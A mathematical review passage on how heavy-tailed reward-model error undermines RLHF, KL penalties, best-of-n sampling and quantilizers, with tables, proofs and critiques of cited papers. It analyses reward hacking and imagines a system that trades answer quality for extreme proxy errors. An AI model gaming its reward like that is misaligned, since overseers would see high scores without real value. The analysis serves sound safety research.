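Raising the threshold slightly removes the options that score just above it, which improves the average true value only if those options are worse on average than the ones that remain. The average therefore peaks at the threshold where E[V | U = t] equals E[V | U > t]. In practice, this peak tends to come a little before very large errors become as common as genuinely excellent options. Two proxies with the same kind of tail can peak at very different levels of selection, because the peak depends on how frequent large errors are as well as how slowly their frequency falls with size.

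El-Mhamdi and Hoang offer a rule of thumb based on the power-law case. The fraction of options kept should be no smaller than ε = √(1/ρ² − 1), where ρ is the overall correlation between proxy and true value. The minimum is about half of all options at a correlation of 0.9 and 14% at 0.99. Selecting the top 1% safely would require a correlation of 0.99995.

These figures are rough guides at best. Even for a uniform true value with power-law error, the average true value of those kept peaks when the fraction kept is about ε/√12, if errors are small. At a correlation of 0.99, that is the top 4%. If error and true value are both normal, stricter selection always raises the average. At a correlation of 0.9, the top half then averages 0.7 standard deviations above the mean and the top 1% averages 2.4, so anyone who followed the rule would forgo most of the benefit. The rule is more useful as a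 reminder that a high overall correlation is little evidence of how well the proxy works at extreme scores.

A heavy-tailed true value can postpone the decline much further. El-Mhamdi and Hoang plot an example in which the density of true value falls like 1/x⁷ and the density of error like 1/x^3.5. They find harm only once selection keeps about one option in 2²², or four million. They give the noise-to-signal ratio as 1/256, but an inverted factor in their formula makes the errors 37 times too large, so the ratio they plot is actually about 1/7. With a ratio of 1/256, a developer who selects by sampling would have to generate about seven trillion answers for each one kept before the decline began.

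The limit can be even more remote. El-Mhamdi and Hoang could not solve the case of a uniform true value with lognormal error. In their numerical computation, which they warn may be unreliable, the average rises, falls and then rises to a new high. Theorem 5 rules out a lasting second rise, because lognormal error is subexponential and a bounded true value has no tail, so the average must return to 0.5. With their settings, though, it comes within 0.01 of 0.5 only when fewer than one option in 10¹⁸⁰ survives, so the theorem's conclusion is irrelevant to any real selection process in this case.

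The reassuring limit in Theorem 6 can also appear only at extremely high thresholds. For example, a proxy might measure a standard normal true value perfectly, except that a fault adds 1,000 points to one option in a million, chosen at random. The error is bounded, so it is light-tailed, and the average true value does go to infinity as the threshold rises.

But the survivors' average true value first peaks at 4.1, when one option in 50,000 survives, then drops to 1.2 when one in 780,000 does. For thresholds between 6 and about 990, practically all the survivors are faulty, and their average true value is close to zero. The average recovers only when the threshold is high enough to select among the faulty options, and it does not return to 4.1 until about one option in 20 billion survives.

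## Training under a KL penalty

Unlike a threshold, RLHF gives credit for every further point of score, less the KL penalty. With Q for the base policy and P for the trained one, the standard objective is to maximize

E_P[U] − β · KL(P‖Q)

Developers hope that if a policy stays close to the base policy, its higher proxy scores will reflect higher true value. Kwa and colleagues prove that a small KL divergence does not guarantee this when the proxy's error is heavy-tailed.

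### A high average for almost no divergence

If a distribution is heavy-tailed and has a finite mean, then for any target M and any budget ε > 0, there is another distribution whose mean is above M and whose KL divergence from the first is below ε (Theorem 1).

The proof constructs a new distribution from the base distribution. Let c be a number, t a threshold larger than c, and q the base probability of a score above t. The new distribution raises this probability to p = c/t by multiplying the probability of every outcome above t by one common factor and that of every outcome below t by another.

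The mean then rises by (p − q) times the difference between the average score above t and the average score below it. If the base mean is zero, the first average is more than t and the second is negative, so the rise is more than (p − q)t = c − qt. Because the base mean is finite, qt goes to zero as t grows, so the rise is at least c in the limit.

The divergence depends only on the two probabilities, because the outcomes on each side of t keep their relative frequencies:

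KL = p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q))

For large t, p exceeds q, so the second term is negative. The first term is at most (c/t) · log(1/q). A heavy tail means that, for every positive a, q is larger than exp(−a·t) once t is large enough. Then log(1/q) is less than a·t, and the divergence is less than c·a. Since a can be as small as we like, the divergence goes to zero as t grows.

The table shows this calculation for a Pareto distribution with tail function 1/x³ and mean 1.5, using c = 10. The last column gives √(2 · KL), the most that the mean of a standard normal distribution can rise for the same divergence.

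| Threshold | Base chance of exceeding it | New chance | New mean | KL (nats) | Largest rise for a normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in a million | 1 in 10 | 16.3 | 1.06 | 1.45 |
| 1,000 | 1 in a billion | 1 in 100 | 16.5 | 0.15 | 0.55 |
| 1 million | 1 in 10¹⁸ | 1 in 100,000 | 16.5 | 0.0003 | 0.024 |
| 1 billion | 1 in 10²⁷ | 1 in 100 million | 16.5 | 0.0000004 | 0.0009 |

The mean can also grow while the divergence shrinks if c increases slowly with t. Kwa and colleagues plot a Student-t example in which the new chance of exceeding t is 1/t^0.8 instead of c/t. Under the same rule, the Pareto law's mean reaches about 150 at a threshold of ten billion, with a divergence of 0.0000005 nats.

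The bound (c/t) · log(1/q) also shows why the exponential is the dividing line. For an exponential tail, log(1/q) equals t, so raising the mean by c in this way gives a KL divergence of about c nats at any high threshold. For a normal tail, log(1/q) is about t²/2, so the divergence grows with the threshold.

### The same calculation in finance

Risk analysts had already encountered this result as a problem with their worst cases. A bank's estimate of the distribution of its losses is imperfect. Breuer and Csiszár (2013), in *Measuring Distribution Model Risk*, propose measuring the resulting risk by the largest expected loss under any plausible distribution, meaning any within a set divergence of the estimate. Glasserman and Xu (2014) show that the worst case can be described explicitly when the divergence is KL, which this literature calls relative entropy. The bank wants to avoid a high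 expected loss, but finding its worst case involves the same maximization that RLHF uses to get a high expected reward.

Kruse, Schneider and Schweizer (2015, *What's in a ball?*) show that this method fails for power laws, lognormals and similar distributions with tails heavier than exponential. Every KL ball around such a distribution, however small, contains distributions with an infinite mean. This is stronger than Theorem 1, which guarantees only arbitrarily high means. For example, a distribution with tail function 1/x has an infinite mean and lies 0.90 nats from the Pareto law in the table. Mixing one part of it with 999 parts of the Pareto law gives a distribution that also has an infinite mean, at a divergence of at most 0.0009 nats.

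The chance of a very large loss can also rise enormously. According to *Distributionally robust tail bounds based on Wasserstein distance and f-divergence* (2021), a distribution within δ nats of a power law with tail 1/x^α can give values above x a probability of up to about δ/(α log x). For the Pareto law and a divergence of one nat, the chance of exceeding a million can thus rise from 1 in 10¹⁸ to about 1 in 40.

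Kruse and colleagues call such worst cases overly pessimistic unless the true mean might be infinite, and they propose a different divergence for distributions like the lognormal. *EVT-Based Rate-Preserving Distributional Robustness for Tail Risk Functionals* (2025) still describes the effect of the choice of divergence on worst-case risk as largely unexplored. A bank can reasonably dismiss an infinite expected loss as implausible, but a developer has less reason to dismiss an infinite average score, because training searches for policies with a high average score.

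### The limit on light-tailed quantities

Theorem 2 complements Theorem 1 by covering quantities that are light-tailed under the base policy. For these, a bound on the KL divergence also bounds the mean, and the possible gain in the mean goes to zero as the divergence does.

A general identity gives a short proof. For any function f of the outcome,

log E_Q[exp(f)] = the largest value of E_P[f] − KL(P‖Q) over all distributions P

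where "largest value" means the least upper bound if no P attains it. This is the Donsker–Varadhan formula, which *Robust Mean Estimation for Optimization* (2025) credits to a 1975 paper by Donsker and Varadhan. Taking f to be s times the deviation of V from its base mean, for some positive s, and rearranging gives

E_P[V] − E_Q[V] ≤ (KL(P‖Q) + ψ(s))/s

where ψ(s) = log E_Q[exp(s(V − E_Q[V]))].

For light-tailed distributions, ψ(s) is finite for some positive s, so the gain has a finite bound. As the divergence shrinks to zero, we can make this bound as small as we like by choosing a small enough s, because ψ(s)/s goes to zero with s. For heavy-tailed distributions, ψ(s) is infinite for every positive s, so the inequality gives no finite bound.

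When V is normal with variance σ², ψ(s) is σ²s²/2, and the best choice of s gives a maximum gain of σ√(2 · KL). Shifting the mean of V without changing its variance attains this bound. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, applies the same bound to RLHF rewards that are sub-Gaussian, meaning that ψ(s) is never larger than σ²s²/2. Experimenters had seen rewards rise roughly with the square root of the divergence, and Mroueh points out that no algorithm could beat that rate under sub-Gaussian tails. For sub-gamma tails, which lie between normal and exponential tails, the bound has a further term proportional to the divergence.

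The table gives the largest possible rise in the mean for three base distributions. The normal and exponential both have a standard deviation of 1.

| KL (nats) | Normal | Exponential | Pareto |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.14 | 0.15 | no limit |
| 1 | 1.4 | 2.1 | no limit |
| 10 | 4.5 | 12.6 | no limit |
| 100 | 14.1 | 104.7 | no limit |

Mroueh suggests that developers could get past the square-root ceiling on the proxy score by using a base model whose rewards have heavier, sub-gamma tails. But if the heavier tail comes from the error, the extra score is also error.

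### From scores to language models

Theorem 1 is about a distribution of numbers, whereas a language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Theorem 3 extends the result to language models using two features of ordinary RLHF: adding a token to a text has only one possible result, and the reward depends only on the finished text.

For a given prompt, the construction multiplies the probability of every complete answer that scores above t by p/q, and that of every other answer by (1 − p)/(1 − q). Answers with the same score keep their relative probabilities, so the divergence between the old and new distributions is the same for text as for scores. Theorem 1 shows that this divergence can be tiny.

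The distribution over complete answers must then be converted into a policy that chooses one token at a time. After any partial answer, the policy gives each possible next token its conditional probability under that distribution, given the tokens so far. Multiplying these probabilities across an answer's tokens gives the answer's probability under the original distribution.

An agent whose actions have uncertain results generally could not do the same, because it cannot make a lucky result more likely without also making the unlucky results of the same action more likely. A language model writing a single answer does not have this problem because it determines the whole text.

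Corollary 1 applies Theorem 3 to the proxy and Theorem 2 to true value. If true value is light-tailed but errors make the proxy heavy-tailed, there is a sequence of policies whose KL divergence from the base policy goes to zero and whose average proxy score goes to infinity, while their average true value approaches one no higher than the base policy's. If the lower tail of true value is also light, their average true value approaches the base policy's.

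Suppose the error follows the Pareto distribution in the first table and the true value is standard normal. At a threshold of a million, the construction raises the average proxy score by about 15 and the average true value by at most 0.024. This holds even if the error and the true value are dependent, because Theorems 1 to 3 do not assume independence.

### An objective without a maximum

Under a heavy-tailed proxy, the RLHF objective therefore has no maximum, whatever the value of β. With a larger β, a policy only has to target higher proxy rewards before its gain exceeds the penalty. With β = 1,000, raising the chance of a proxy reward above 1,000 to 1 in 100 gains 15 points and incurs a penalty of 151. Raising the chance of a reward above a million to 1 in 100,000 gains the same 15 points for a penalty of 0.29.

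These theorems show that such policies exist, but not that training finds them. In the Pareto example, only one in 10¹⁸ of the base policy's answers scores above a million, so a developer who trains on sampled answers would almost certainly never see one. Kwa and colleagues say the low-divergence policies are only one of many families that score highly. They think it more likely that proxy score and divergence both grow without limit during training, in which case true value might grow too.

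They are more pessimistic about a common variant, in which developers keep adjusting β to hold the divergence near a target. By Theorem 2, true value then has a finite upper limit, and they think it would probably end near its starting level. They imagine an AI system that can adjust the quality of its ordinary answers, how often it gives answers with extreme errors, and how extreme those errors are. Once the average proxy score is large, the system gains more by trading quality for more extreme errors than by making the errors rarer.

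In the Pareto example, one nat of divergence raises the mean of a standard normal true value by at most 1.4. The same nat can instead raise the chance of an error above a million to about 1 in 37, which adds about 40,000 to the average score. An ideal optimizer with a fixed limit on divergence would therefore use almost none of it to raise the true value. A real optimizer would behave this way only if it could find the errors.

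### Exponential tilting

The objective has a maximum only if the average of exp(U/β) under the base policy is finite. Call this average Z. If it is finite, the tilted policy

P\*(y) = Q(y) · exp(U(y)/β)/Z

reweights each answer y according to its score. Taking logarithms gives U(y) = β log Z + β log(P\*(y)/Q(y)). Substituting this into the objective gives, for every policy P,

E_P[U] − β · KL(P‖Q) = β log Z − β · KL(P‖P\*)

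The last divergence is zero if P is the tilted policy and positive otherwise. So only the tilted policy maximizes the objective, and the maximum is β log Z, as the Donsker–Varadhan formula implies.

If Z is infinite, no policy is best. A developer could discard every answer that scores above some cut-off and tilt the rest. The objective would then equal β log of the part of Z that comes from the remaining answers. That part grows without limit as the cut-off rises, and so does the objective.

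Z is infinite at every β if the proxy is heavy-tailed, finite at every β if its tail is lighter than every exponential, and finite only for large enough β if its tail is exponential.

Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, use the tilted policy to calculate the exact gain in reward. The logarithm of P\*(y)/Q(y) is U(y)/β − log Z. Averaging it under P\* gives KL(P\*‖Q), and averaging its negative under Q gives KL(Q‖P\*). When the two are added, log Z cancels, which leaves

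E_P\*[U] − E_Q[U] = β · (KL(P\*‖Q) + KL(Q‖P\*))

This shows that the square-root relationship between reward and divergence is not universal. Their claim that it disproves the relationship is too strong, because the relationship holds exactly for a normal reward. In that case, both divergences equal σ²/(2β²), so the formula gives a gain of σ²/β, which equals σ√(2 · KL).

They also say that the result places no restrictions on the distribution of rewards. But the formula assumes that a best policy exists, and under heavy-tailed rewards there is none. Their method of estimating the ideal trade-off between reward and divergence could not reveal this problem, because it replaces Z with an average over a finite sample of answers, which is always finite. With their 10,000 answers per prompt, the estimated divergence can never exceed log 10,000, or 9.2 nats, however heavy the tail.

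Their experiments give another reason not to treat the trained policy as the ideal one. They trained models on summarization and safety tasks with PPO and GRPO, two widely used reinforcement learning algorithms. The trained policies scored well below the estimated ideal at every divergence tested.

### Independent errors with light tails

Theorem 4 covers the favorable case, in which error and true value are both light-tailed and true value has no upper bound. Under the best policy, the average true value then goes to infinity as β goes to zero. The theorem as written does not require error and true value to be independent, but Kwa and colleagues state elsewhere in the paper that this is necessary.

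The weight exp(U/β) is the product of exp(V/β) and exp(X/β). Because true value V and error X are independent, reweighting by exp(U/β) changes each distribution separately and leaves them independent. The new distribution of true value is the old one reweighted by exp(V/β), as if the developer had optimized true value directly with the same β.

We still need to show that this pushes true value to its upper limit. For any level c such that V has some chance of exceeding c + 1, every value above c + 1 gains weight relative to every value below c by a factor of at least exp(1/β). This factor goes to infinity as β goes to zero, so the mean of V eventually exceeds c, by the same reasoning as for Theorem 6. This argument is safer than the published proof, whose last step appears to assume that average true value goes to infinity, which is what the theorem is meant to prove.

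If the true value is normally distributed with variance τ², tilting raises its mean by τ²/β. If the error is also normal, with variance σ², its mean rises by σ²/β. The true value then accounts for a fixed share of any increase in the mean score, τ²/(τ² + σ²), however small β is.

### The exponential boundary

The argument above assumes that a tilted policy exists at every β, but light-tailed errors don't guarantee this. Suppose the error is exponential with rate 1 and true value is an independent standard normal. Tilting multiplies the error's density, exp(−x), by exp(x/β). After normalization, this gives an exponential density with rate 1 − 1/β, which exists only when β > 1. The tilted error then has mean β/(β − 1), and true value has mean 1/β after tilting.

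| β | Mean error | Mean true value | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.1 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.43 |
| 1.1 | 11 | 0.91 | 8.0 |
| 1.01 | 101 | 0.99 | 95.9 |

As β falls to 1, the average error goes to infinity, while the average true value approaches only 1. When β is 1 or less, Z is infinite and there is no best policy. Theorem 4 takes the limit as β goes to zero, so in this example it refers to policies that do not exist.

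The same ceiling of 1 appears when a developer keeps only answers that score above a high threshold. With exponential error of rate λ, a threshold reweights true value V by exp(λV), and a KL penalty with β = 1/λ produces the same reweighting.

With β below 1, true value may or may not improve. Raising the mean error from 1 to m adds m − 1 − log m nats of KL divergence. At β = 0.9, raising it to 1,001 increases the objective by about 106, and the gain grows without limit as the mean error rises further. An optimizer could therefore exceed any given value of the objective without improving true value, though it might also improve it along the way.

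Theorem 4 therefore needs a stronger condition on the error, namely that E[exp(sX)] is finite for every positive s. Normal and bounded errors meet it. If true value also has finite exponential moments at every s, a best policy exists for every β and the conclusion holds as stated. If true value has an exponential tail, its average already goes to infinity as β falls to the boundary, below which no best policy exists.

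### Fixing β or fixing the divergence

At a given β, an error independent of true value does not change the average true value under the ideal policy, provided that policy exists. But the error does increase that policy's KL divergence from the base policy. If true value and error are both standard normal, a KL divergence of 2 nats raises average true value by 1.4, compared with 2 if the proxy had no error.

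The loss can be much greater when errors are rare and large. In the earlier example, a proxy measures a standard normal true value perfectly, except that a fault adds 1,000 points to one answer in a million, chosen at random. With β = 1, the ideal policy almost always gives answers whose scores the fault has raised. It still gives more weight to the better ones among them, so average true value rises by 1, as it would without the fault. The divergence is 14.3 nats, of which the fault accounts for 13.8.

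Suppose the developer instead sets a budget of 10 nats and adjusts β to meet it. The ideal policy gives faulty answers 76% of the time, and average true value rises by only 0.015. Without the fault, the same budget would raise it by 4.5. The error is bounded, so Theorem 4 applies and true value eventually increases without limit as the budget grows. But almost none of that increase occurs until the budget exceeds the 13.8 nats needed to make every answer faulty.

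Monteiro Paes and colleagues compare the average true value reached by optimizing the proxy with that reached by optimizing true value directly, at the same β. They conclude that the gap grows as errors get larger and as β gets smaller, because the error enters their formula through exp(X/β). But if the error is independent of true value, the covariance in their formula is zero, so there is no gap at any β for which both ideal policies exist. Their explanation of reward hacking therefore requires an error that depends on true value.

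They also justify a common remedy, averaging the scores of several reward models. If the models' scores are bounded and equal the true value on average, optimizing their mean approaches optimizing the true value as the number of models, n, grows. The difference between the two results shrinks in proportion to 1/√n.

The boundedness assumption matters because averaging does not remove a heavy tail. By the single big jump principle, when the average of n independent errors is very large, one of the errors is almost always about n times that average. For Pareto errors with tail function 1/x³, the probability that the average exceeds a high level x is about n · 1/(nx)³, or 1/(n²x³). Averaging ten models therefore makes extreme errors 100 times rarer but leaves the tail exponent unchanged. At a threshold of a million, the KL divergence needed for the construction in Theorem 1 increases only from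 0.00029 to 0.00034 nats.

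## Choosing the best of n samples

A developer can optimize a proxy without training anything. In best-of-n sampling, the base policy writes n answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the developer returns the answer with the highest score. A larger n means stronger selection. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) describe the method in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* as one of the most widely used ways to improve answers by spending more computation after training.

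Best-of-n is closely related to keeping only the answers above a threshold. If the second-highest score is t, the winner is a random draw from the base policy's answers that score above t, so its expected true value is E[V | U > t]. Averaging this over the distribution of t gives the expected true value of best-of-n.

As n grows, the second-highest score rises past any fixed level, so Theorems 5 and 6 also apply to best-of-n. The chosen sample's expected true value rises without limit under the light-tailed conditions of Theorem 6 and returns to its starting level under the heavy-tailed conditions of Theorem 5. As with a threshold, the expected true value never falls below that level when the error is independent.

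### An experiment with synthetic scores

Kwa and colleagues simulated best-of-n with independent true values and errors. They drew the true value V from a normal distribution or a Student-t with 10 degrees of freedom, each with a standard deviation of 2. The error X came from a normal, a Student-t with 3 or 5 degrees of freedom, a lognormal or a Lévy distribution. The Lévy distribution has infinite variance. The other errors had a standard deviation of 1, which gave a correlation of 0.89 between proxy and true value. For each of the ten combinations, they varied n from 1 to 65,536 and ran 100 trials.

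- With normal error, average true value rose steadily with n.
- With Student-t or lognormal error, it rose and then began to decline at an n of around 100 or 1,000 in five of the six combinations.
- In the sixth, where V had 10 degrees of freedom and X had 5, the reported peak was around 100,000. That is above the stated maximum of 65,536, so the later decline that Kwa and colleagues also report must lie outside the stated range.
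- With Lévy error, true value never rose significantly above zero.

We can explain most of this by comparing how large the true value and the error get in n draws. The table gives the value that each exceeds once in n draws, calculated from the distributions. The lognormal column assumes that the logarithm has variance 1 and that the error has mean zero.

| n | V normal | V Student-t (10) | X normal | X Student-t (5) | X Student-t (3) | X lognormal |
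|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.7 | 4.9 | 2.3 | 2.6 | 2.6 | 4.0 |
| 1,000 | 6.2 | 7.4 | 3.1 | 4.6 | 5.9 | 9.4 |
| 10,000 | 7.4 | 10.2 | 3.7 | 7.5 | 12.8 | 18.3 |
| 100,000 | 8.5 | 13.5 | 4.3 | 12.0 | 27.7 | 32.2 |

When V is normal and X has 3 degrees of freedom, the largest of 100 true values is typically well above the largest of 100 errors. The two are nearly equal at 1,000 samples, and the largest error typically exceeds the largest true value beyond about 1,200. At 10,000 samples, the highest score usually belongs to an answer with a huge error and an ordinary true value.

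The other crossings roughly match the reported peaks. Lognormal error overtakes true value at an n of about 200 or 300, depending on V. When V has 10 degrees of freedom, error with 3 degrees of freedom overtakes it at about 3,000 and error with 5 degrees of freedom at about 360,000, which explains why the sixth combination peaked so late. When V is normal, error with 5 degrees of freedom overtakes it just below 10,000, well after the reported peak.

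The average should peak before the crossing. Between n = 1,000 and n = 10,000, the one-in-n value of a normal V rises by only a fifth, so a modest increase in the share of winners with huge errors is enough to cancel the gain. The reported peaks are also imprecise, because each average comes from 100 trials with a standard deviation of 2 and so has a standard error of about 0.2.

Normal error never overtakes a normal V, because the error's one-in-n value is always half of V's. At n = 65,536, the selected answer's true value averages about 7.7, compared with 8.6 if the developer could rank answers by true value. At the other extreme, when error follows a standard Lévy distribution, one in ten draws exceeds 63, so error dominates even at small n.

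Kwa and colleagues describe the declines as consistent with Theorem 5, but the theorem does not cover the combination of Student-t true value and lognormal error. A lognormal tail eventually falls faster than any power law, so true value has the heavier tail and must eventually recover and rise without limit as n grows. With the lognormal in the table, however, V's tail overtakes the error's only at values that about one draw in 10⁶³ would reach, so no experiment could show the recovery.

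### The most that best-of-n can change

Best-of-n can return an answer only if it appears among the n samples, and the chance of that is at most n times the answer's probability under the base policy. So best-of-n can make an answer at most n times as likely.

The divergence from the base policy is limited too. Let u be the winner's percentile among the base policy's scores, written as a number between 0 and 1. All n answers fall below u with probability uⁿ, so the winner's percentile has density n·uⁿ⁻¹, while a random answer's has density 1. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, use this density to show how quickly selection concentrates at the top: at n = 64, nearly half of all winners come from the top 1% of scores. The KL divergence is the average of the density's logarithm:

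KL = ln n + (n − 1) · E[ln u] = ln n − (n − 1)/n

The last step uses E[ln u] = −1/n. The resulting formula is exact when no two answers have the same score and an upper bound otherwise. It gives 3.6 nats at n = 100 and 10.1 nats at n = 65,536.

Best-of-n therefore cannot produce the policies of Theorem 1, which combine a huge average score with almost no divergence. One of those policies raised the chance of a Pareto score above 1,000 from 1 in a billion to 1 in 100, a ten-million-fold increase. Best-of-n would need at least ten million samples per prompt to raise the chance that much. With 65,536 samples, the highest Pareto score averages about 55.

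But the cap limits only how much selection can change, and that change may not help. In the synthetic experiment, true value declined even though n was never large enough for the tiny-divergence policies.

### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor proposed a similar limit in 2016 for AI agents that choose among actions. Her "quantilizer" ranks actions by the proxy and picks at random from the top fraction q, measured by the base policy's probabilities. This is threshold selection that keeps a fixed fraction, and it makes no action more than 1/q times as likely as it is under the base policy.

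Because of the cap, the quantilizer's expected harm is at most 1/q times the base policy's, for any non-negative measure of harm. This guarantee does not depend on the error's tail or on independence. If the base policy gives a disastrous answer once in ten million times, a quantilizer with q = 1/1,000 gives one at most once in 10,000 times, even if the reward model gives every disaster the top score. Best-of-n with n = 1,000 has the same guarantee.

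When q = 1/n, the two methods have the same cap but select slightly differently. A quantilizer that keeps the top 1% always returns a sample from that group, whereas the best of 100 samples falls outside it in 37% of cases. The quantilizer's divergence is ln n, about one nat more than best-of-n's.

Neither guarantee ensures any improvement. With independent heavy-tailed error, a quantilizer's true gain approaches zero as q shrinks, just as it does for any other threshold. The developer must still choose a q or an n at which selection helps.

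### How quickly the gain disappears

Gui and colleagues study best-of-n with a bounded true value and independent error. They find the same limits as for a high threshold, and also calculate how quickly the gain disappears. Under Student-t error with k degrees of freedom, the gain shrinks like n^(−1/k) for large n, so it halves with eight times as many samples if k is 3, but only with about a billion times as many if k is 30.

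The simulations used a uniformly distributed true value, n up to 512, and six levels of correlation between proxy and true value. When errors had 2.5 to 6 degrees of freedom, true value clearly declined at all six correlations, though the decline was later and smaller at higher correlations. With 30 degrees of freedom, true value was still rising at n = 512, although in theory it must eventually fall.

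Testing at small n cannot show that larger n is safe. Gui and colleagues prove that if two reward models differ only in the top fraction δ of their scores, and true value lies between 0 and 1, the average true value of their best-of-n picks differs by at most nδ. A fault confined to the top millionth of scores therefore changes the average true value at n = 1,000 by no more than 0.001. A test at that n could not detect the fault, but the fault could decide the result at n = 10 million.

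### Declines with real reward models

Researchers have found similar declines with real reward models, usually on problems with checkable answers. Huang and colleagues tested best-of-n on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, with several base policies. Accuracy rose and then fell as n increased, while the proxy score kept rising. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) reports the same rise and fall on GSM8K.

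Gui and colleagues looked for declines in accuracy in public data with 32 answers per prompt, covering 13 reward models on five tasks. In six of the 65 combinations of model and task, answers in the top eighth of scores were correct less often than the average answer, and all six involved writing code. With Eurus-RM-7B, accuracy peaked at n = 2 and fell 5.9 percentage points by n = 32. With three other reward models, accuracy fell as soon as n exceeded 1, with losses of 7.6 to 17.1 points.

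Independent error cannot explain those three, because it never lowers the average below its starting level. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) distinguishes four possible patterns: steady improvement, improvement followed by decline, decline followed by improvement, and immediate decline. The last two cannot occur if the error is independent. So a decline in accuracy is not enough to show that a reward model has heavy-tailed error.

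Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, give an explanation that works even with normal scores. They treat best-of-n as a contest between the highest-scoring correct answer and the highest-scoring incorrect one. If correct answers have the higher mean score μ_c but incorrect answers have the larger standard deviation σ_w, correct answers win at small n and incorrect ones at large n. The largest of n normal scores is roughly the mean plus √(2 ln n) standard deviations, so the two are about equal when

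n = exp((μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²))

With standard deviations of 1 and 1.5, the crossing is at n = 7 if the means differ by 1, and at about n = 3,000 if they differ by 2. The formula is only approximate, partly because it ignores how often the base policy answers correctly.

Yano and colleagues used six reward models to score 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 combinations of problem and language model. Correct answers had higher average scores, but the scores of incorrect answers often varied more. The error in these scores therefore depends on whether the answer is correct.

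### Stopping before the decline

If a developer knows where the decline starts, the simplest remedy is to draw fewer samples. Yano and colleagues estimate this point without knowing which answers are correct. They fit a mixture of two normal distributions to the scores drawn so far and treat the distribution with the higher mean as the correct answers. If the other distribution has the larger spread, they stop once n reaches the estimated point, but never before 32 samples. With the reward model most affected by declines, the rule improved accuracy on problems where accuracy had declined and reduced computation. It did not improve accuracy on problems where accuracy kept rising.

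This rule assumes that the reward model gives correct answers higher scores on average and that scores are roughly normally distributed. A fault that has not yet appeared among the samples cannot affect the estimate.

Gui and colleagues use answers whose correctness they have checked. On half of the data, they estimate whether true value declines among the top scores. If it does, they choose a limit on n and test it on the other half. Compared with always drawing 32 samples, the limit improved accuracy by 0.85 percentage points across all 65 combinations and by 9.2 points in the six problem cases.

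Their measure of the top scores and ordinary ranking accuracy both predicted where a limit would help, and the difference between the two was within the margin of error. Overall accuracy can in principle be high even when the tail is bad, but this was rare in these data, where n was at most 32.

### A chi-squared penalty

A developer can also keep the penalty of RLHF but measure distance differently. The chi-squared divergence of a new distribution P from an old one Q is

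χ²(P‖Q) = the sum over all outcomes x of Q(x) · (P(x)/Q(x) − 1)²

KL divergence takes the logarithm of the ratio P(x)/Q(x), whereas chi-squared divergence squares it, so making a rare answer vastly more common produces a very large chi-squared divergence. In the Pareto example above, making scores over 1,000 ten million times likelier gives a KL divergence of 0.15 nats but a chi-squared divergence of about 100,000.

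This divergence limits the change in the average of any quantity with finite variance. The change in the average of V is

E_P[V] − E_Q[V] = E_Q[(P/Q − 1) · (V − E_Q[V])]

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this is at most √(Var_Q(V) · χ²). The same bound holds for the proxy, even a heavy-tailed one, as long as its variance is finite. A power law with tail 1/x³ meets this condition, so its mean can no longer rise without limit when the divergence is small. The bound fails for a tail of 1/x^1.5, which has infinite variance.

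If the proxy has finite variance, maximizing E_P[U] − β · χ² therefore has a solution for every β, which was not true under a KL penalty. The best policy multiplies each answer's probability by

max(U − c, 0)/(2β)

where c is the cut-off at which the probabilities add up to 1. This weight grows only in proportion to the score, whereas a KL penalty makes it grow exponentially.

When β is large enough that c lies below nearly all scores, average true value rises by about Cov(U, V)/(2β). If the error is independent of V, this covariance equals the variance of V, so the gain does not depend on the error's tail. For example, if V is normal with standard deviation 2 and the error is Student-t with 3 degrees of freedom and standard deviation 1, the best policy at β = 5 raises average true value by about 0.4 and the average proxy score by about 0.5.

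As β falls, the cut-off c rises. The weight max(U − c, 0) is a blend of all thresholds above c, so Theorem 5 applies again and the true gain eventually vanishes. A chi-squared penalty therefore prevents catastrophic Goodhart at moderate β, but not if the developer keeps lowering β.

The same inequality also gives a guarantee that requires neither light tails nor independence. Let r be the correlation between proxy and true value under the base policy, and measure both gains in standard deviations. The proxy minus r times true value has variance 1 − r², so its average can rise by at most √((1 − r²) · χ²). Rearranging gives

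gain in V ≥ (gain in U − √((1 − r²) · χ²))/r

The largest possible gain in U is √χ². With a correlation of 0.89, as in the synthetic experiment, true value must rise if the policy achieves more than 45% of that maximum.

The chi-squared divergence of best-of-n is (n − 1)²/(2n − 1), or about n/2, so the guarantee soon stops applying as n grows. If scores are normal, the best of 10 samples achieves 75% of the largest gain in mean score possible at its divergence, and the best of 100 achieves 36%. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover the best of 100, although its expected true value is still rising with n if the error is normal and independent.

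Laidlaw and colleagues propose penalizing changes in the states an agent visits instead of changes in its actions. Kwa and colleagues point out that this approach still has the weakness they found if the penalty is still a KL divergence.

### Pessimistic sampling

Huang and colleagues apply a chi-squared penalty without training. They define a base policy's "coverage" of a better policy as one plus the chi-squared divergence between them. They prove that on some problems, any method falls short of the better policy by at least √C · ε/4, where C is the coverage and ε is the reward model's root-mean-square error under the base policy. For C = 100 and ε = 0.1, the shortfall is at least 0.25. A reward model that is accurate on typical answers can therefore be too inaccurate on rare ones for any method to match the better policy.

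Best-of-n can match the best achievable guarantee if n is well chosen and the better policy it is compared against doesn't make any answer far more likely than the base policy does. Its performance can decline once n passes a critical value. An alternative, InferenceTimePessimism, draws n answers and accepts or rejects them so that the result approximates the best policy under a chi-squared penalty. Drawing more samples makes the approximation more accurate without strengthening the selection, so performance does not decline as n grows. It resembles χPO, an earlier method that applies a chi-squared penalty during training.

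The drawback is that selection stops improving once the penalty takes effect. In *Best-of-Tails*, Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026) try to avoid this by adjusting the penalty for each prompt. They choose it from a family of divergences ranging from KL to chi-squared, using the Hill estimator, a standard measure of tail heaviness calculated from the highest scores. The heavier the estimated tail, the closer the penalty is to chi-squared.

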